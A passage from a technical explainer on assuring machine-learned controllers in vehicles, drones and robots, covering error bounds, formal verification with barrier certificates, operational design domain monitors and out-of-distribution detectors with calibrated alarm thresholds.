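where n is the number of training examples, d measures the complexity of the model family and δ is the accepted probability that the limit fails. With d equal to one million and ten million examples, the result is about 0.55. A network that made no errors in training might thus be wrong in up to 55 per cent of cases in operation, which is no help to anyone. EASA acknowledges that for large models such bounds are often too loose without an unreasonable amount of data.

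A separate test set gives a bound on a model's error rate that does not depend on the model's complexity. After 10,000 independent tests, developers can be 95 per cent confident that the true error rate is at most about 1.2 percentage points above the measured one. This bound is useful for comparing perception networks, but it is far too coarse for failures that should happen no more than once in 10 million kilometres.

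### Proof over a region

A test checks one point, whereas a proof can cover all the infinitely many points in a region. Verification software for neural networks typically takes a box of inputs and calculates limits that the output cannot exceed anywhere in the box. A tiny network with one input shows how this works. It computes

y = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1)

for x between 0 and 2. The true output rises from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. Suppose the software has to prove that y is never negative. If it bounds the two terms separately, the first lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so y lies between −1 and 2. This is correct but too loose to settle the question. If the software splits the box at x = 1, it obtains limits of 0 and 1 for the left half and 0 and 2 for the right half, which completes the proof. More refined software keeps track of the fact that both terms depend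 on the same x, and so needs fewer splits.

For the braking controller, such a proof might show that the network commands full braking whenever the speed is between 24 and 25 metres per second and the gap is between 46 and 50 metres. For a camera network, the region is harder to describe. Engineers can specify the set of all images that differ from a given photograph by at most a small amount in each pixel, but not the set of all images of a stationary lorry in the rain. EASA accordingly considers formal methods promising for checking robustness but, given the state of research in 2024, limited to local evaluations.

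Even a proof about every command in a region does not establish that the car stays safe over time, since that also depends on how the plant responds. Engineers can prove the stronger claim with a *certificate function*, which assigns a number B(x) to every state x. For a barrier function, a common type, Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, list three conditions:

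- B is zero or positive in every starting state.
- B is negative in every unsafe state.
- Wherever B is zero or positive, dB/dt + α(B) ≥ 0, where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0.

Under the third condition, B may fall while it is well above zero, but it cannot drop below zero. A system that starts with B at or above zero therefore never reaches an unsafe state.

For the braking car on a dry road, let d be the gap in metres and v the speed in metres per second. With a maximum deceleration of 7 metres per second squared and a required gap of 1 metre, a suitable function is

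B = d − 1 − v²/14.

B is the distance left over after an emergency stop, beyond a 1-metre margin. Under full braking, the gap shrinks at rate v and the speed falls at 7 metres per second squared, so dB/dt = −v + v = 0. B therefore stays constant, and a car that begins full braking with B at or above zero stops at least 1 metre short. At 25 metres per second, B reaches zero at a gap of 45.6 metres.

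### What the proof assumes

The calculation relies on a braking deceleration of 7 metres per second squared. On a wet road with worn tyres, the car can reach only 3.5, so dB/dt becomes −v/2 and B falls below zero. A car that began to brake at 45.6 metres would hit the vehicle at about 63 kilometres per hour, even though every step of the proof was correct.

The proof also assumes that the controller knows d and v. In Cai and Koutsoukos's simulated brake, rain raised the distance error to almost 11 metres. If the perception network overestimates the gap by that much, the calculated B is too high by the same amount. Developers can add a margin of, say, 12 metres, but they then need evidence that the error never exceeds it. For a camera network that evidence comes from tests, which have limited coverage and statistical certainty, so the conclusion about the car is only as certain as the tests.

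Certificates also differ in whether they cover the actions the controller takes or only the actions available to it. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) verifies that at least one permitted action satisfies the third condition. For the braking car, this would establish that full braking keeps the car safe, but not that the learned controller actually brakes.

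### How large a system can be

For a car on a straight road, engineers can find B by hand. For more complicated plants, researchers train a neural network to act as B, then have to prove that the network meets the conditions everywhere. Vertovec and colleagues divide the state space into triangles, or their equivalents in higher dimensions, and calculate linear bounds on the network, its slope and the dynamics in each one. These bounds may prove that the conditions hold there, prove that they don't, or be inconclusive. If they are inconclusive, the software splits the triangle along its longest edge and tries again.

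On one benchmark, a certificate network with two layers of 64 neurons took 1.7 seconds to verify, compared with 635 seconds for an established solver. The largest network, with layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons, took 145 seconds, while the solver timed out. The number of state variables was a greater obstacle than network size. A system with two state variables and a controllable input needed 4,608 regions and about 6 seconds. A pole balanced on a moving cart, which has four state variables, needed more than 3 million regions and 36 minutes. Better hardware than the old desktop computer used for these tests would help, but the number of regions tends to grow exponentially with the number of variables.

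Systems with a suitable structure can avoid this growth. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) verifies *monotone* systems, in which a higher starting state never leads to a lower state later. In the paper's traffic model, for example, more cars on a stretch of motorway now never mean fewer cars on any stretch later. If the unsafe states are those above some threshold, such as a critical traffic density, the highest corner of a cell is its worst case, so a system that is safe from that corner is safe from the whole cell.

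The largest system in the experiments is a network of 13,659 coupled oscillators based on a model of a power grid. The method certified it in 13 minutes with 13,666 simulator queries. It also certified a motorway with 1,000 sections in 9 minutes. On a model of animal populations, an existing tool succeeded with two species but had not finished with three after 12 hours, whereas the new method handled 100 species in 10 seconds.

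The proofs assume that the simulator behaves exactly like the real system and that the system is monotone. The braking car fails the second assumption because braking does not preserve the order between states. If two cars have the same speed, the one closer to the obstacle should brake harder, so a moment later it is closer but slower, and neither car's state is higher than the other's in every variable. Alavi and colleagues note that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, but all their experiments use systems that are already monotone. Certifying a power grid with thousands of variables therefore does not show that the method can certify a robot with 30 joints.

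### Checking certificates during operation

If a certificate covers too many states to verify in advance, a computer can verify it during operation for only the states the system is about to reach. Suppose a proof needs 100 grid points along each dimension. A six-dimensional state space then needs 10¹² grid points, while a single path through it needs only about 100. Nobody knows the whole path in advance, but the next few seconds are fairly predictable.

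Henzinger and colleagues use this in a monitor for a simulated satellite approaching another. At each step, the monitor calculates all the states the satellite could reach within a set time, given its thrust limits. If none is unsafe, it does nothing more. Otherwise it checks the certificate near the boundary where B is zero, but only in the region the satellite could reach. The certificate is a ReLU network, so it consists of flat pieces, and on each piece the conditions reduce to linear inequalities that a computer can check quickly.

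The proof depends on the monitor's timing. If the monitor observes the satellite every ε seconds and has to guarantee the next h seconds, each check must look 2ε + h seconds ahead and finish in less than ε seconds. The satellite's controller acts every 0.1 seconds, and the average check took less than 16 milliseconds even when the monitor looked 20 seconds ahead.

Verification in advance took 50 seconds for a certificate with two layers of 8 neurons and 253 seconds for one with four such layers. For eight layers of 16 neurons, it had not finished after two hours. For sixteen layers of 16 neurons, it found a violation in 6 seconds, so that certificate was invalid. The monitor then checked the same certificate from 323 random starting points. It found violations in 5 cases when it checked 4 seconds ahead and in 181 when it checked 20 seconds ahead. Over short periods, most flights therefore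 stayed away from the places where the certificate fails. A violation means that the proof does not hold at that point, but it does not necessarily lead to a collision.

This method can show that a flight is safe for the next few seconds, but the operator cannot use it before launch to show that the whole flight will be safe. It still depends on a model of the satellite's motion. Henzinger and colleagues also warn that checks take longer near the boundary of the certified region, and that a satellite close to leaving the region may not have enough time for a fail-safe response.

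### What an update does to old evidence

Suppose the braking developers complete their 30 million kilometres without a failure and then retrain the network to cope better with glare. The old version drove those kilometres, not the new one. Retraining can change any of the network's weights, and each weight may affect the response to many scenes, so an improvement in glare can make the controller worse at dusk. Applying the rule of three to the old run therefore gives no upper bound on the new version's failure rate, however small the change was meant to be.

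Developers can recover some of the evidence by replaying the old recordings through the new network. If the new network issues the same commands throughout, it would have driven the same kilometres without a failure, so those kilometres also count as evidence for it, provided the developers did not use the recordings for training. Where the commands differ, the car would have reached different positions and its camera would have recorded different images. The old recording can't show what would have happened next, so the developers need a simulator or new drives.

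EASA warns that if developers change the data or the training after a poor test result, the test set may become invalid and they may need a new, independent one. If they choose changes that improve the test score, the score probably overstates how well the model does on new data. The list of cells to cover remains useful after an update, but the developers have to rerun the tests, and a scenario they have used for training no longer provides independent evidence.

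An update can change how a network behaves even if the network isn't retrained. Before a network runs in an aircraft, engineers usually convert it to another file format, sometimes change how it stores numbers, and move it to different hardware. EASA expects them to verify that none of these steps has harmed the model's properties, to assess differences between the training computer and the aircraft's, such as their mathematical libraries, and to repeat the performance evaluation on the test data. Its 2024 guidance excludes systems that continue to learn in operation, which would need these checks repeated indefinitely.

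Proofs are easier to renew than evidence from miles driven. If a proof concerns the controller's network, developers must rerun the verification software after each update. This may take minutes or hours instead of years, although the new network may fail verification. A certificate that refers only to the plant and the actions available to it, like the one for full braking, remains valid after any update to the controller. It stops being valid when the plant changes, for instance when the owner fits tyres with less grip.

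## Monitoring the declared conditions

Tests and proofs of a controller apply only while the conditions they assume hold, so the machine has to check those conditions as it operates. An operational design domain (ODD) monitor compares current measurements with the written ODD. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) describes research gradually moving from treating the ODD as a fixed description towards using it for monitoring and fallback decisions.

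### From a written condition to a running check

To turn a written condition into a check, engineers must choose a measurable quantity, a permitted range, a sampling rate and a rule for missing data. This is easy for speed, but "moderate rain" first needs a definition in terms of sensor readings. Torens, Gupta and colleagues, in *From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-based Aviation Systems*, cite an ODD language with a DETERMINE statement for this purpose. In its example, rain counts as light when droplet size and rain rate are both below fixed values. Other conditions are easy to write in an ODD but harder to measure. For example, a sensor may not be able to distinguish cobblestone from concrete.

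The same paper describes a way to automate much of the remaining work for drones at the German Aerospace Center (DLR). Engineers enter the limits in a graphical tool, for example an altitude of 20 to 50 metres with warnings below 25 and above 45. Software translates these limits into RTLola, a language for writing monitors. An engineer still has to match each parameter to a signal in the aircraft's log by hand. The log gave altitude in millimetres above sea level, but the ODD used metres above the ground, so the engineers had to adjust the unit and the reference height. A mistake at this step may go unnoticed. If someone enters the braking car's speed limit as 90, meaning kilometres per hour, and the sensor reports metres per second, the alarm will not sound until the car exceeds 324 kilometres per hour.

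Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2025), in *A Tutorial on Stream-based Monitoring*, explain how RTLola works. It treats the readings from each sensor as a stream of values. Equations compute further streams from these, such as a moving average, and a trigger raises an alarm when its condition becomes true. Some checks run whenever a reading arrives and others at a fixed rate. The fixed-rate checks are necessary because a monitor that only reacted to new readings would stop working when the sensor froze. For the braking car, the speed condition takes four lines:

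```
input speed: Float
trigger speed > 25.0 "outside the ODD: speed"
trigger speed > 23.0 "warning: speed"
trigger @10Hz speed.aggregate(over: 1s, using: count) < 45 "outside the ODD: no speed data"
```

The sensor should send 50 readings per second. Ten times a second, the last line counts the readings from the past second and raises an alarm if there are fewer than 45. *Automatic Optimizations for Stream-based Monitoring Languages* (2020) has a similar rule that requires at least 10 satellite positioning readings every two seconds.

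RTLola also requires engineers to specify a default for values that do not exist yet. In the tutorial, a drone's monitor raises an alarm if another aircraft is close and approaching. The default distance is large, so the monitor raises no alarm before it receives a measurement. That is reasonable when no other aircraft has appeared, but an ODD monitor needs a default that does raise an alarm. As Torens and Gupta's team point out, the system cannot safely use the learned component if the sensors cannot determine a condition. Some conditions, such as the weather along the route, may require data from outside the vehicle, and *Extending RTLola with External Data Queries* (2026) adds a way to request that data.

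### A monitor for the braking controller

The table shows a small monitor for the braking car, with invented figures. A full monitor would also include daylight, snow and ice. The table omits tread depth, which the car has no sensor to measure.

| Condition | Signal | Limit | Warning band | Checks per second | Missing data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Wheel sensors | 25 m/s | 23 to 25 m/s | 50 | Outside after about 0.2 s |
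| Rain | Windscreen sensor, averaged over 10 s | 8 mm per hour | 6 to 8 mm per hour | 1 | Outside after 5 s |
| Road type | Satellite position and map | Paved | Pavement ends within 200 m | 10 | Outside after 1 s |
| Camera health | Images received in the past second | At least 25 of 30 | 25 to 27 | 10 | Gaps lower the count |

The car is outside its ODD as soon as any condition fails. A warning band gives notice before that happens, and the notice equals the width of the band divided by how fast the monitored quantity changes. If the car accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, the speed band gives one second, which is enough for software to stop accelerating but not for a person to take over. A band wide enough to give a person time would produce warnings throughout ordinary driving. The map shows the end of the pavement in advance, which gives eight seconds' notice at 25 metres per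 second.

When a reading hovers around a limit, a simple monitor switches back and forth between modes, which engineers call *chattering*. To prevent this, the braking monitor registers an exit at once but allows re-entry only after every reading has stayed clear of its limit and its warning band for 10 seconds. RTLola can express the delay as a check that a condition was true throughout the past 10 seconds. The check defaults to "false" until 10 seconds of data exist, so the car also starts each trip outside its ODD.

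Suppose the averaged rain rate rises above 8 millimetres per hour, falls to 7 after 30 seconds and falls to 5 after 50 seconds. The car re-enters its ODD after 60 seconds, provided the other conditions hold. With a single limit and no delay, it would have re-entered after 30 seconds and left again if the rain had briefly strengthened. The second limit and the delay prevent this switching, but here they also make the controller unavailable for 30 seconds while conditions are within its limits.

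### The DLR flight tests

DLR tested an ODD monitor on a drone that stood in for an air taxi. Before landing, the air taxi has to establish that nobody is on the landing pad, and a neural network looks for people in images from a downward-facing camera. Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, set the network's ODD from the available training data and their engineering judgement. It is narrower than the range of conditions in which the drone itself may fly:

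| Condition | Drone | Person detector |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 0 to 100 m | 20 to 50 m |
| Speed | 0 to 15 m/s | 0 to 10 m/s |
| Camera angle from vertical | −45° to +45° | −10° to +10° |

Each limit has its own sub-monitor, which uses sensors other than the camera. The altitude monitor, for instance, subtracts the ground's elevation on a terrain map from the drone's altitude as measured by satellite positioning. Another sub-monitor checks the drone's position against four overlapping *geofences*, virtual boundaries that keep it over the kind of ground the developers had prepared the network for. A separate image monitor measures the brightness, saturation, entropy (a stand-in for contrast) and quantity of edges in each image. The system treats a detection as trustworthy only if neither the ODD monitor nor the image monitor finds a problem.

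In October 2022 the team flew the same route twelve times at an airfield near Cochstedt, with mannequins in place of people on all but the first flight. They deliberately left the ODD on some flights, with altitudes of 10 and 80 metres, speeds of 15 metres per second and camera tilts of 45 degrees. The camera recorded 6,993 images, and the team labelled 587 of them, chosen at random. Across all labelled images, 74 per cent of the network's detections were correct (its precision) and it found 51 per cent of the mannequins (its recall). Within the ODD, precision was 96 per cent and recall 87 per cent.

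These results support monitoring the ODD, although some of the excluded flights were far outside the limits. The results do not show that 50 metres is a better limit than 45 or 60. The network also missed about one mannequin in eight when every declared condition held, which would be a serious failure rate for a landing aircraft. Torens and Jünger's team expect repeated images to help, since the network can process up to 15 per second while the aircraft hovers. But successive images are very similar, so the network may well miss the same person repeatedly.

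On the last flight, the team blurred the images by putting three layers of transparent tape over the lens. The sub-monitors for altitude, speed and camera angle could not have detected the blur, because all three were within their limits. The edge measurement distinguished the blurred images, where it was at most 0.01, from the others, where it was at least 0.1. Brightness, saturation and entropy hardly changed. This was a single, severe fault at one site, and subtler blur would probably be harder to detect.

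The monitor was not connected to the autopilot. In the proposed design, a warning light for the pilot comes on when an image is outside the ODD, and a counter shows how many such images occurred in the past 30 seconds. The paper leaves open whether the network may be reactivated after an exit from the ODD. Keeping it off would avoid chattering, but could make it unavailable for much of a flight.

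### Switching to a component within its own ODD

A drone could carry several detectors with narrow ODDs instead of one with a wide ODD. In *Context-Aware Input Selection Using Operational Design Domain*, Torens, Schirmer and Durak propose a selector that decides which detectors to run. It uses a model of how the drone can move to list the drone's possible states at the next step. It then activates the smallest set of detectors such that at least one is within its ODD in each of those states.

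The main example is a drone with two altimeters. A LiDAR altimeter, which uses laser pulses, works up to 30 metres above the ground, and a GPS-based one works from 15 to 1,000 metres. The drone can climb or descend 5 metres per step, and the selector gives LiDAR priority where both work.

| Altitude now | Possible next altitudes | Valid at all of them | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 5, 10, 15 m | LiDAR | LiDAR |
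| 20 m | 15, 20, 25 m | LiDAR and GPS | LiDAR |
| 30 m | 25, 30, 35 m | GPS | GPS |

At 30 metres the LiDAR altimeter is still within its ODD but could leave it a moment later, so the selector switches early. The same method can switch between person detectors trained for different altitudes. Developers could then add a detector for 40 to 60 metres without retraining or recertifying the existing ones. This is probably the design's main advantage.

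The guarantee ensures that a valid component is active whenever one exists, but not that one always exists. In the example, the LiDAR altimeter also needs more than 40 per cent battery charge because it uses more power. A drone about to land, at 10 metres with 35 per cent charge, is therefore outside both ODDs. The selector also needs the altitude to choose an altimeter, so a wrong reading could make it choose the wrong one. Torens and his co-authors assume that components switch on instantly, and had not yet tested the method in flight.

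### Monitors learned from simulated failures

Someone has to write down the limits for all these monitors. *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023) reports from interviews that practitioners struggle to find suitable conditions to monitor. One reason is that they cannot break the model into parts and analyse how each might fail.

An alternative is to learn the limits from failures in simulation. *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy* (Torfah, Junges and colleagues, 2021) did this for TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a runway. Its neural network uses images from a wing-mounted camera to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centreline. The aircraft had to get within 2.5 metres of the line in 10 seconds and stay there.

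The team ran 500 simulations with varied weather, times of day and starting positions. For each moment, they recorded signals that could be observed on an aircraft in operation. They labeled the moment "safe" if the aircraft met the requirement in at least eight of ten later time steps, counted after a five-step gap that allowed time for a response. They then trained a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, to predict the label from the signals. They weighted the errors so that the tree would miss fewer dangerous situations, accepting more false alarms in return.

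The first monitor used only the weather, time of day and starting position. It raised alarms mainly on clear afternoons, when the aircraft's shadow caused the network to make errors. Even with this monitor, the aircraft often left the runway near the 1,000-foot markers, where black skid marks covered the centreline. The team added skid marks as an input and trained a second monitor on ten-step sequences. This monitor raised an alarm after ten steps over skid marks, and a stand-in for a human pilot steered the aircraft back.

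The second monitor worked because people had noticed that information about skid marks was missing. This information was readily available in the simulator, but a real aircraft would need to get it from a runway map or another vision system, which could make its own mistakes.

Torfah and Junges's team also describe how to refine a monitor with *counterexamples*, which are simulated runs in which it raised a false alarm or missed a violation. Developers run the system with a candidate monitor, collect the counterexamples, use them to improve the monitor, and repeat. Cluitmans's bachelor's thesis, *Learning Predictive Monitors for Autonomous Vehicles Using Binary Decision Trees* (2025), applied a version of this method to a simulated car approaching a parked one. In simple scenes, collisions became very rare and the alarm rate was stable. In more complex scenes, the trees overfitted and raised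 far too many alarms, which tends to make people ignore a monitor.

Cluitmans counted collisions as well as missed alarms, because a correct prediction can still come too late. At 25 metres per second on a dry road, the car needs about 45 metres to stop, so an alarm one second (25 metres) before reaching a stationary vehicle would not prevent a collision. A learned monitor could help with grip, which the car cannot measure directly. It could use temperature, wheel slip and the difference between commanded and actual deceleration to predict a long stopping distance. But the counterexamples will not include diesel film or black ice unless the simulator does.

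### Exits that raise no alarm

An ODD monitor can check only conditions that someone has listed and that the sensors report correctly. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, show how a monitor can miss a violation of a listed condition. Their neural network finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft, and its ODD requires clear daylight without fog or rain. The data set contained no weather information, so their ODD monitor checked only the aircraft's position and orientation. They then altered 2,212 test images with artificial fog, blur, noise and changes in brightness. The fog violated the ODD, but the monitor could not detect it because the position data had not changed. Statistical measures of how unusual an image is can catch some of these cases.

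A sensor can also report a false value at the normal rate. If the braking car's rain sensor sticks at zero, it still sends one reading per second, so the rule for missing data isn't triggered. *Monitoring Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) describes RTLola checks that can expose such a fault by comparing two sensors, provided the sensors fail independently. Wiper activity would not be an independent check on a car whose rain sensor controls the wipers, because the stuck sensor would also keep them off.

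Conditions that the monitor must recognise are the most difficult. The braking monitor takes the road type from a map, which may be out of date if a road crew has removed the asphalt. A neural network could detect gravel in camera images, but the monitor would then depend on another learned component with its own envelope. A car whose ODD excludes freeway construction zones has to recognise a zone before it can register that it has left the ODD. If it fails to recognise the zone, the monitor gives the same output as on an ordinary road.

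Developers can't tell how often the monitor misses an exit from the ODD by reading its log. If a car leaves its ODD 100 times and the monitor detects 95 of the exits, the log contains only those 95, each with an alarm. To find the other five, developers need an independent record, such as video that people have checked.

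## Detecting conditions nobody listed

An ODD monitor checks only the conditions somebody wrote down. The braking car's list does not include smoke from a burning field, a cracked lens or a road covered in fallen blossom. To catch such cases, engineers add a detector that compares each input with the training data. It computes an *OOD score*, which rises as the input becomes less like the training data, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The detector can therefore react to smoke even though nobody listed it. But many unfamiliar scenes are harmless, so it can raise false alarms, and it can miss dangerous scenes that resemble the training data.

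### Unusual input, wrong output and task failure

Engineers use such scores to look for an unusual input, a wrong output from the model, or a coming failure of the whole task. For the braking car, these can occur separately:

| Situation | Unusual input? | Wrong output? | Failure coming? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blossom covers the road, and the car brakes normally | Yes | No | No |
| Thin smoke adds 4 metres to the distance estimate, with 40 metres to spare | Yes | Yes | No |
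| The network misjudges a common type of lorry | No | Yes | Yes |
| The road looks dry but has a film of diesel on it | No | No | Yes |

The lorry is an example of an error that Hodge and colleagues distinguish from gaps in the data. A model can fail to learn something in its training data, such as a particular traffic sign, because developers tuned the training for the best overall score. The diesel film is closer to what statisticians call *concept shift*, in which the distribution of inputs, p(x), stays the same but the correct response to a given input, p(y|x), changes. No score based only on the camera images can detect this. Hodge and colleagues criticise studies that treat "in distribution" as safe and "out of distribution" as unsafe.

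Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, describe a two-armed robot that plugs in cables in a data centre. Their score rose when the robot abandoned an attempt to grasp a cable, which was rare in the training data but not a failure. The score also rose when the robot fumbled a cable and dropped it. Although the task had just failed, the score returned to normal once the cable was out of the cameras' view, because images of empty grippers were common in the training data.

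Each purpose also requires different data. To detect unusual inputs, developers need only examples of normal operation. To detect wrong outputs, they need correct answers to compare with, such as measured distances. To train a detector directly on task failures, they need recordings of failed runs, which are costly and sometimes dangerous to collect.

### Distance from the training data

Before a network computes its output, it turns the image into a list of numbers called *features*. Developers can run all the training images through the network and record the mean of the features, μ, and their covariance matrix, Σ, which describes how much each feature varies and which ones vary together. The *Mahalanobis distance* D of a new input x with features f(x) is given by

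D² = (f(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ).

With a single feature, D is the number of standard deviations from the mean. With several, it also reflects unusual combinations of values. Suppose one feature represents brightness and another the sharpness of shadows. Both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9 because bright days usually have sharp shadows. An image with both features at 2 has a D of 2.1. An image with brightness at 2 and shadows at −2, such as sunlit fog, has a D of 8.9, although neither value is unusual by itself. A network may have hundreds of features, and real features rarely have such clear meanings.

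Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, apply this distance to vision-language-action models, which are robot controllers that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. These models plan a short series of actions at once, so *VLA-FAIL* computes a separate mean and covariance for each position in the series and uses the largest distance as the score. The models generate actions by refining random noise, which would make the features vary even if the scene did not. *VLA-FAIL* therefore always computes the score with the same noise. Preparing the method takes one pass through the training data and requires no examples of failure.

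The formula treats the training data as a single cloud around the mean. If half the images were taken by day and half at night, the mean may correspond to dusk, for which there are no images. Suppose a single feature clusters around −3 at night and 3 by day, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each cluster. An input at 0 then has a distance of zero, while a typical daytime image has a distance of about 1, so the unfamiliar input appears more normal than the training data. Measuring the distance to the nearest training example avoids this problem but requires more storage and computation.

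Neither distance helps if the features don't capture the difference. Hodge and colleagues call this the *feature gap*, where two objects with quite different meanings can have a similar texture or shape. They report that detectors still do worse on such *near-OOD* inputs than on obviously foreign ones. Making a detector more sensitive to subtle differences tends to make it more sensitive to noise too.

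### Disagreement in an ensemble

An *ensemble* is a group of models trained for the same task, usually from different random starting weights. The models tend to agree where the training data constrain them and may disagree elsewhere. If five networks estimate the gap to a vehicle at 41, 40, 42, 39 and 40 metres, the standard deviation is about 1 metre. Estimates of 35, 62, 48, 80 and 51 metres have a standard deviation of about 15 metres, which suggests that the scene is unfamiliar.

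Disagreement does not reveal errors that all the members share. If rain makes every network overestimate the gap by 11 metres, they agree perfectly. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, express this for K answers, where answer k has a systematic error b_k and a random error ε_k. The expected squared error of the average answer is

‖(1/K) Σ b_k‖² + (1/K²) Σ E‖ε_k‖².

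Adding members to an ensemble reduces its random error if the members' random errors are of similar size, but it reduces the systematic error only if the members' systematic errors cancel. Li and colleagues tested this with a simulated robot arm whose controller had learned each task from a single written instruction. The controller succeeded in 85.6 per cent of runs with that instruction and 47.6 per cent with a reworded one. Querying it with three rewordings at each step and using the action closest to the other two raised success to only 53.2 per cent, and the errors that the rewordings had in common remained.

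Ensembles also take more computation to run. In the same study, querying one large controller with four instructions took about three times as long as querying it once, even though the queries shared the image processing. Developers can approximate an ensemble with less computation by randomly switching off parts of a single network, but Hodge and colleagues consider both such approximations and ordinary ensembles insufficient for most safety-critical uses during operation.

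### Reconstruction and prediction errors

An *autoencoder* is a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. Developers train it only on normal images, so it should rebuild unfamiliar ones badly. An image's score is its *reconstruction error*, usually the average squared difference between the original and rebuilt pixels.

This average depends on how many pixels change, which may have little to do with danger. In an image of 1,280 by 720 pixels, a distant pedestrian 20 pixels wide and 50 high occupies about 0.1 per cent of the area. Blossom across the road could produce a far larger error. An autoencoder may also rebuild a simple unfamiliar image well, such as one of dense fog. Ward and colleagues cite evidence that some models that estimate the probability of an image assign high probabilities to anomalous images, because they capture correlations between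 neighbouring pixels more than the content of the scene.

The fourth kind of score measures the mismatch between the observed next state and the one a model predicted from the present state and the chosen action. Suppose the car is travelling at 25 metres per second and brakes fully. On a dry road it should decelerate at 7 metres per second squared, reaching 23.6 metres per second after 0.2 seconds. On the diesel film it decelerates at only 3 metres per second squared, reaching 24.4 metres per second in the same time. The difference of 0.8 metres per second is easy to measure, so this score can detect a danger that the camera images do not show.

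But the car has to brake hard before the mismatch appears. Gentle braking at 1 metre per second squared works normally even on diesel. If the car begins full braking 46 metres from a stationary vehicle, the score reveals the problem within about 5 metres, but the car now needs 104 metres to stop, so the correct detection comes too late.

A learned *world model* extends this method to camera images. Ward and colleagues' model uses recent images, joint positions and actions to predict a distribution over a compressed form of the next observation. They tested two scores, the prediction error and the width of the predicted distribution, which measures the model's uncertainty. Uncertainty was the more reliable score on the cable-handling robot. They suggest this is probably because a single prediction can match the outcome by chance even in unfamiliar conditions.

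If a robot plans several actions ahead, an even simpler method is to compare the unexecuted part of the previous plan with the start of the new one, as Seligmann and colleagues do. Large, persistent differences suggest that the controller is behaving erratically. Because a single change of plan can be reasonable, they smooth the score heavily, giving 90 per cent of the weight to its old value and 10 per cent to the new measurement at each step. After a sudden change, the score needs 10 steps to cover 65 per cent of the difference. A robot that steadily carries out the wrong plan would still get a good score. *Sentinel*, a monitor described in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), addresses such cases by using a vision-language model to assess from video whether the robot is making progress.

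### Changes spread over many inputs

Some shifts cannot be detected from any single input. In the earlier example, 5 per cent of the braking car's stops happened in rain, and in another city 40 per cent did. One rainy stop is normal in both places. If the rate were still 5 per cent, the developers would expect about 5 rainy stops in 100 independent stops, and the chance of 15 or more would be less than 1 in 1,000. A monitor that counts rainy stops could therefore raise an alarm at 15.

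For a continuous score, engineers can compare recent values with the training values using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. Hodge and colleagues argue that monitors need both short and long time frames. A lighting failure in a warehouse appears at once, whereas the plants around an agricultural robot change over weeks. But the stops are not really independent, since one wet week could produce 15 rainy stops without any lasting change. This lack of independence also affects the thresholds for single inputs.

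### Calibrating the threshold

*Conformal calibration* sets an alarm threshold from held-out data so that the error rate has a guaranteed upper limit. Suppose the braking developers record 19 further trips in normal conditions and note the highest OOD score in each. The four highest of these are 6.1, 6.8, 7.4 and 9.0. The developers want false alarms on at most 10 per cent of normal trips, so α = 0.1. With n held-out scores in ascending order, the threshold is the score at rank

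r = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. *SentryVLA* (2026) uses the same rule to limit errors in a score for robot actions. Here r = 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the threshold is 7.4.

The guarantee follows from counting. If the next normal trip resembles the other 19, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined order. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top two places, a probability of 2/20, or 10 per cent. This argument works for any score and any distribution, as long as the scores are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of them is equally likely.

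A false-alarm limit of 1 per cent requires at least 99 trips, and a limit of 0.1 per cent requires at least 999. With fewer trips, the required rank is higher than the number of scores, so the threshold becomes infinite. The 10 per cent false-alarm rate is an average over all the calibration sets the developers might have collected. With 19 trips, about one set in 12 would lead to a true rate above 20 per cent. With 999, the true rate would usually be between 8 and 12 per cent.

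This calibration does not limit how many dangerous trips the detector misses. A detector that produced random numbers would satisfy the guarantee but detect only about 10 per cent of dangerous trips. To limit misses, developers need scores from trips with faults. With 19 such scores and the threshold set at the second-lowest, the detector misses at most 10 per cent of further trips with the same mix of faults.

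Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, use examples of faults to calibrate a monitor that triggers a fallback. In their simulation, an aircraft steers along a runway using a network trained on clear mornings. In 20 runs without the monitor, rain began after 20 seconds, the network's position estimates degraded immediately, and the aircraft left the runway every time. Their safety guarantee holds even if the out-of-distribution score is poor, although a poor score makes the system more cautious than necessary. The guarantee covers the kinds of fault in the calibration data, so it may not cover a fault that nobody anticipated.

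### Frames that depend on each other

Suppose the braking developers calibrate on single images instead of whole trips and limit false alarms to 0.1 per cent of images. The camera takes 30 images per second, so a ten-second approach to a vehicle contains 300. Neighbouring images are nearly identical, so false alarms tend to come in bursts, and the share of approaches with a false alarm depends on how they are grouped. It could be as low as 0.1 per cent, if each burst fills a whole approach, or as high as 30 per cent, if no approach has more than one false alarm. If the images' scores were independent, it would be 26 per cent.

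Correlation also makes a calibration set less informative than its size suggests. Ten thousand images from ten sunny drives are evidence from only ten drives. The way engineers compute some scores adds more dependence. If a monitor compares a ten-step forecast with what happened and repeats this at every step, neighbouring scores share nine of their ten steps. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) examines the effect of this overlap and warns that it can become stronger when a model adapts during operation.

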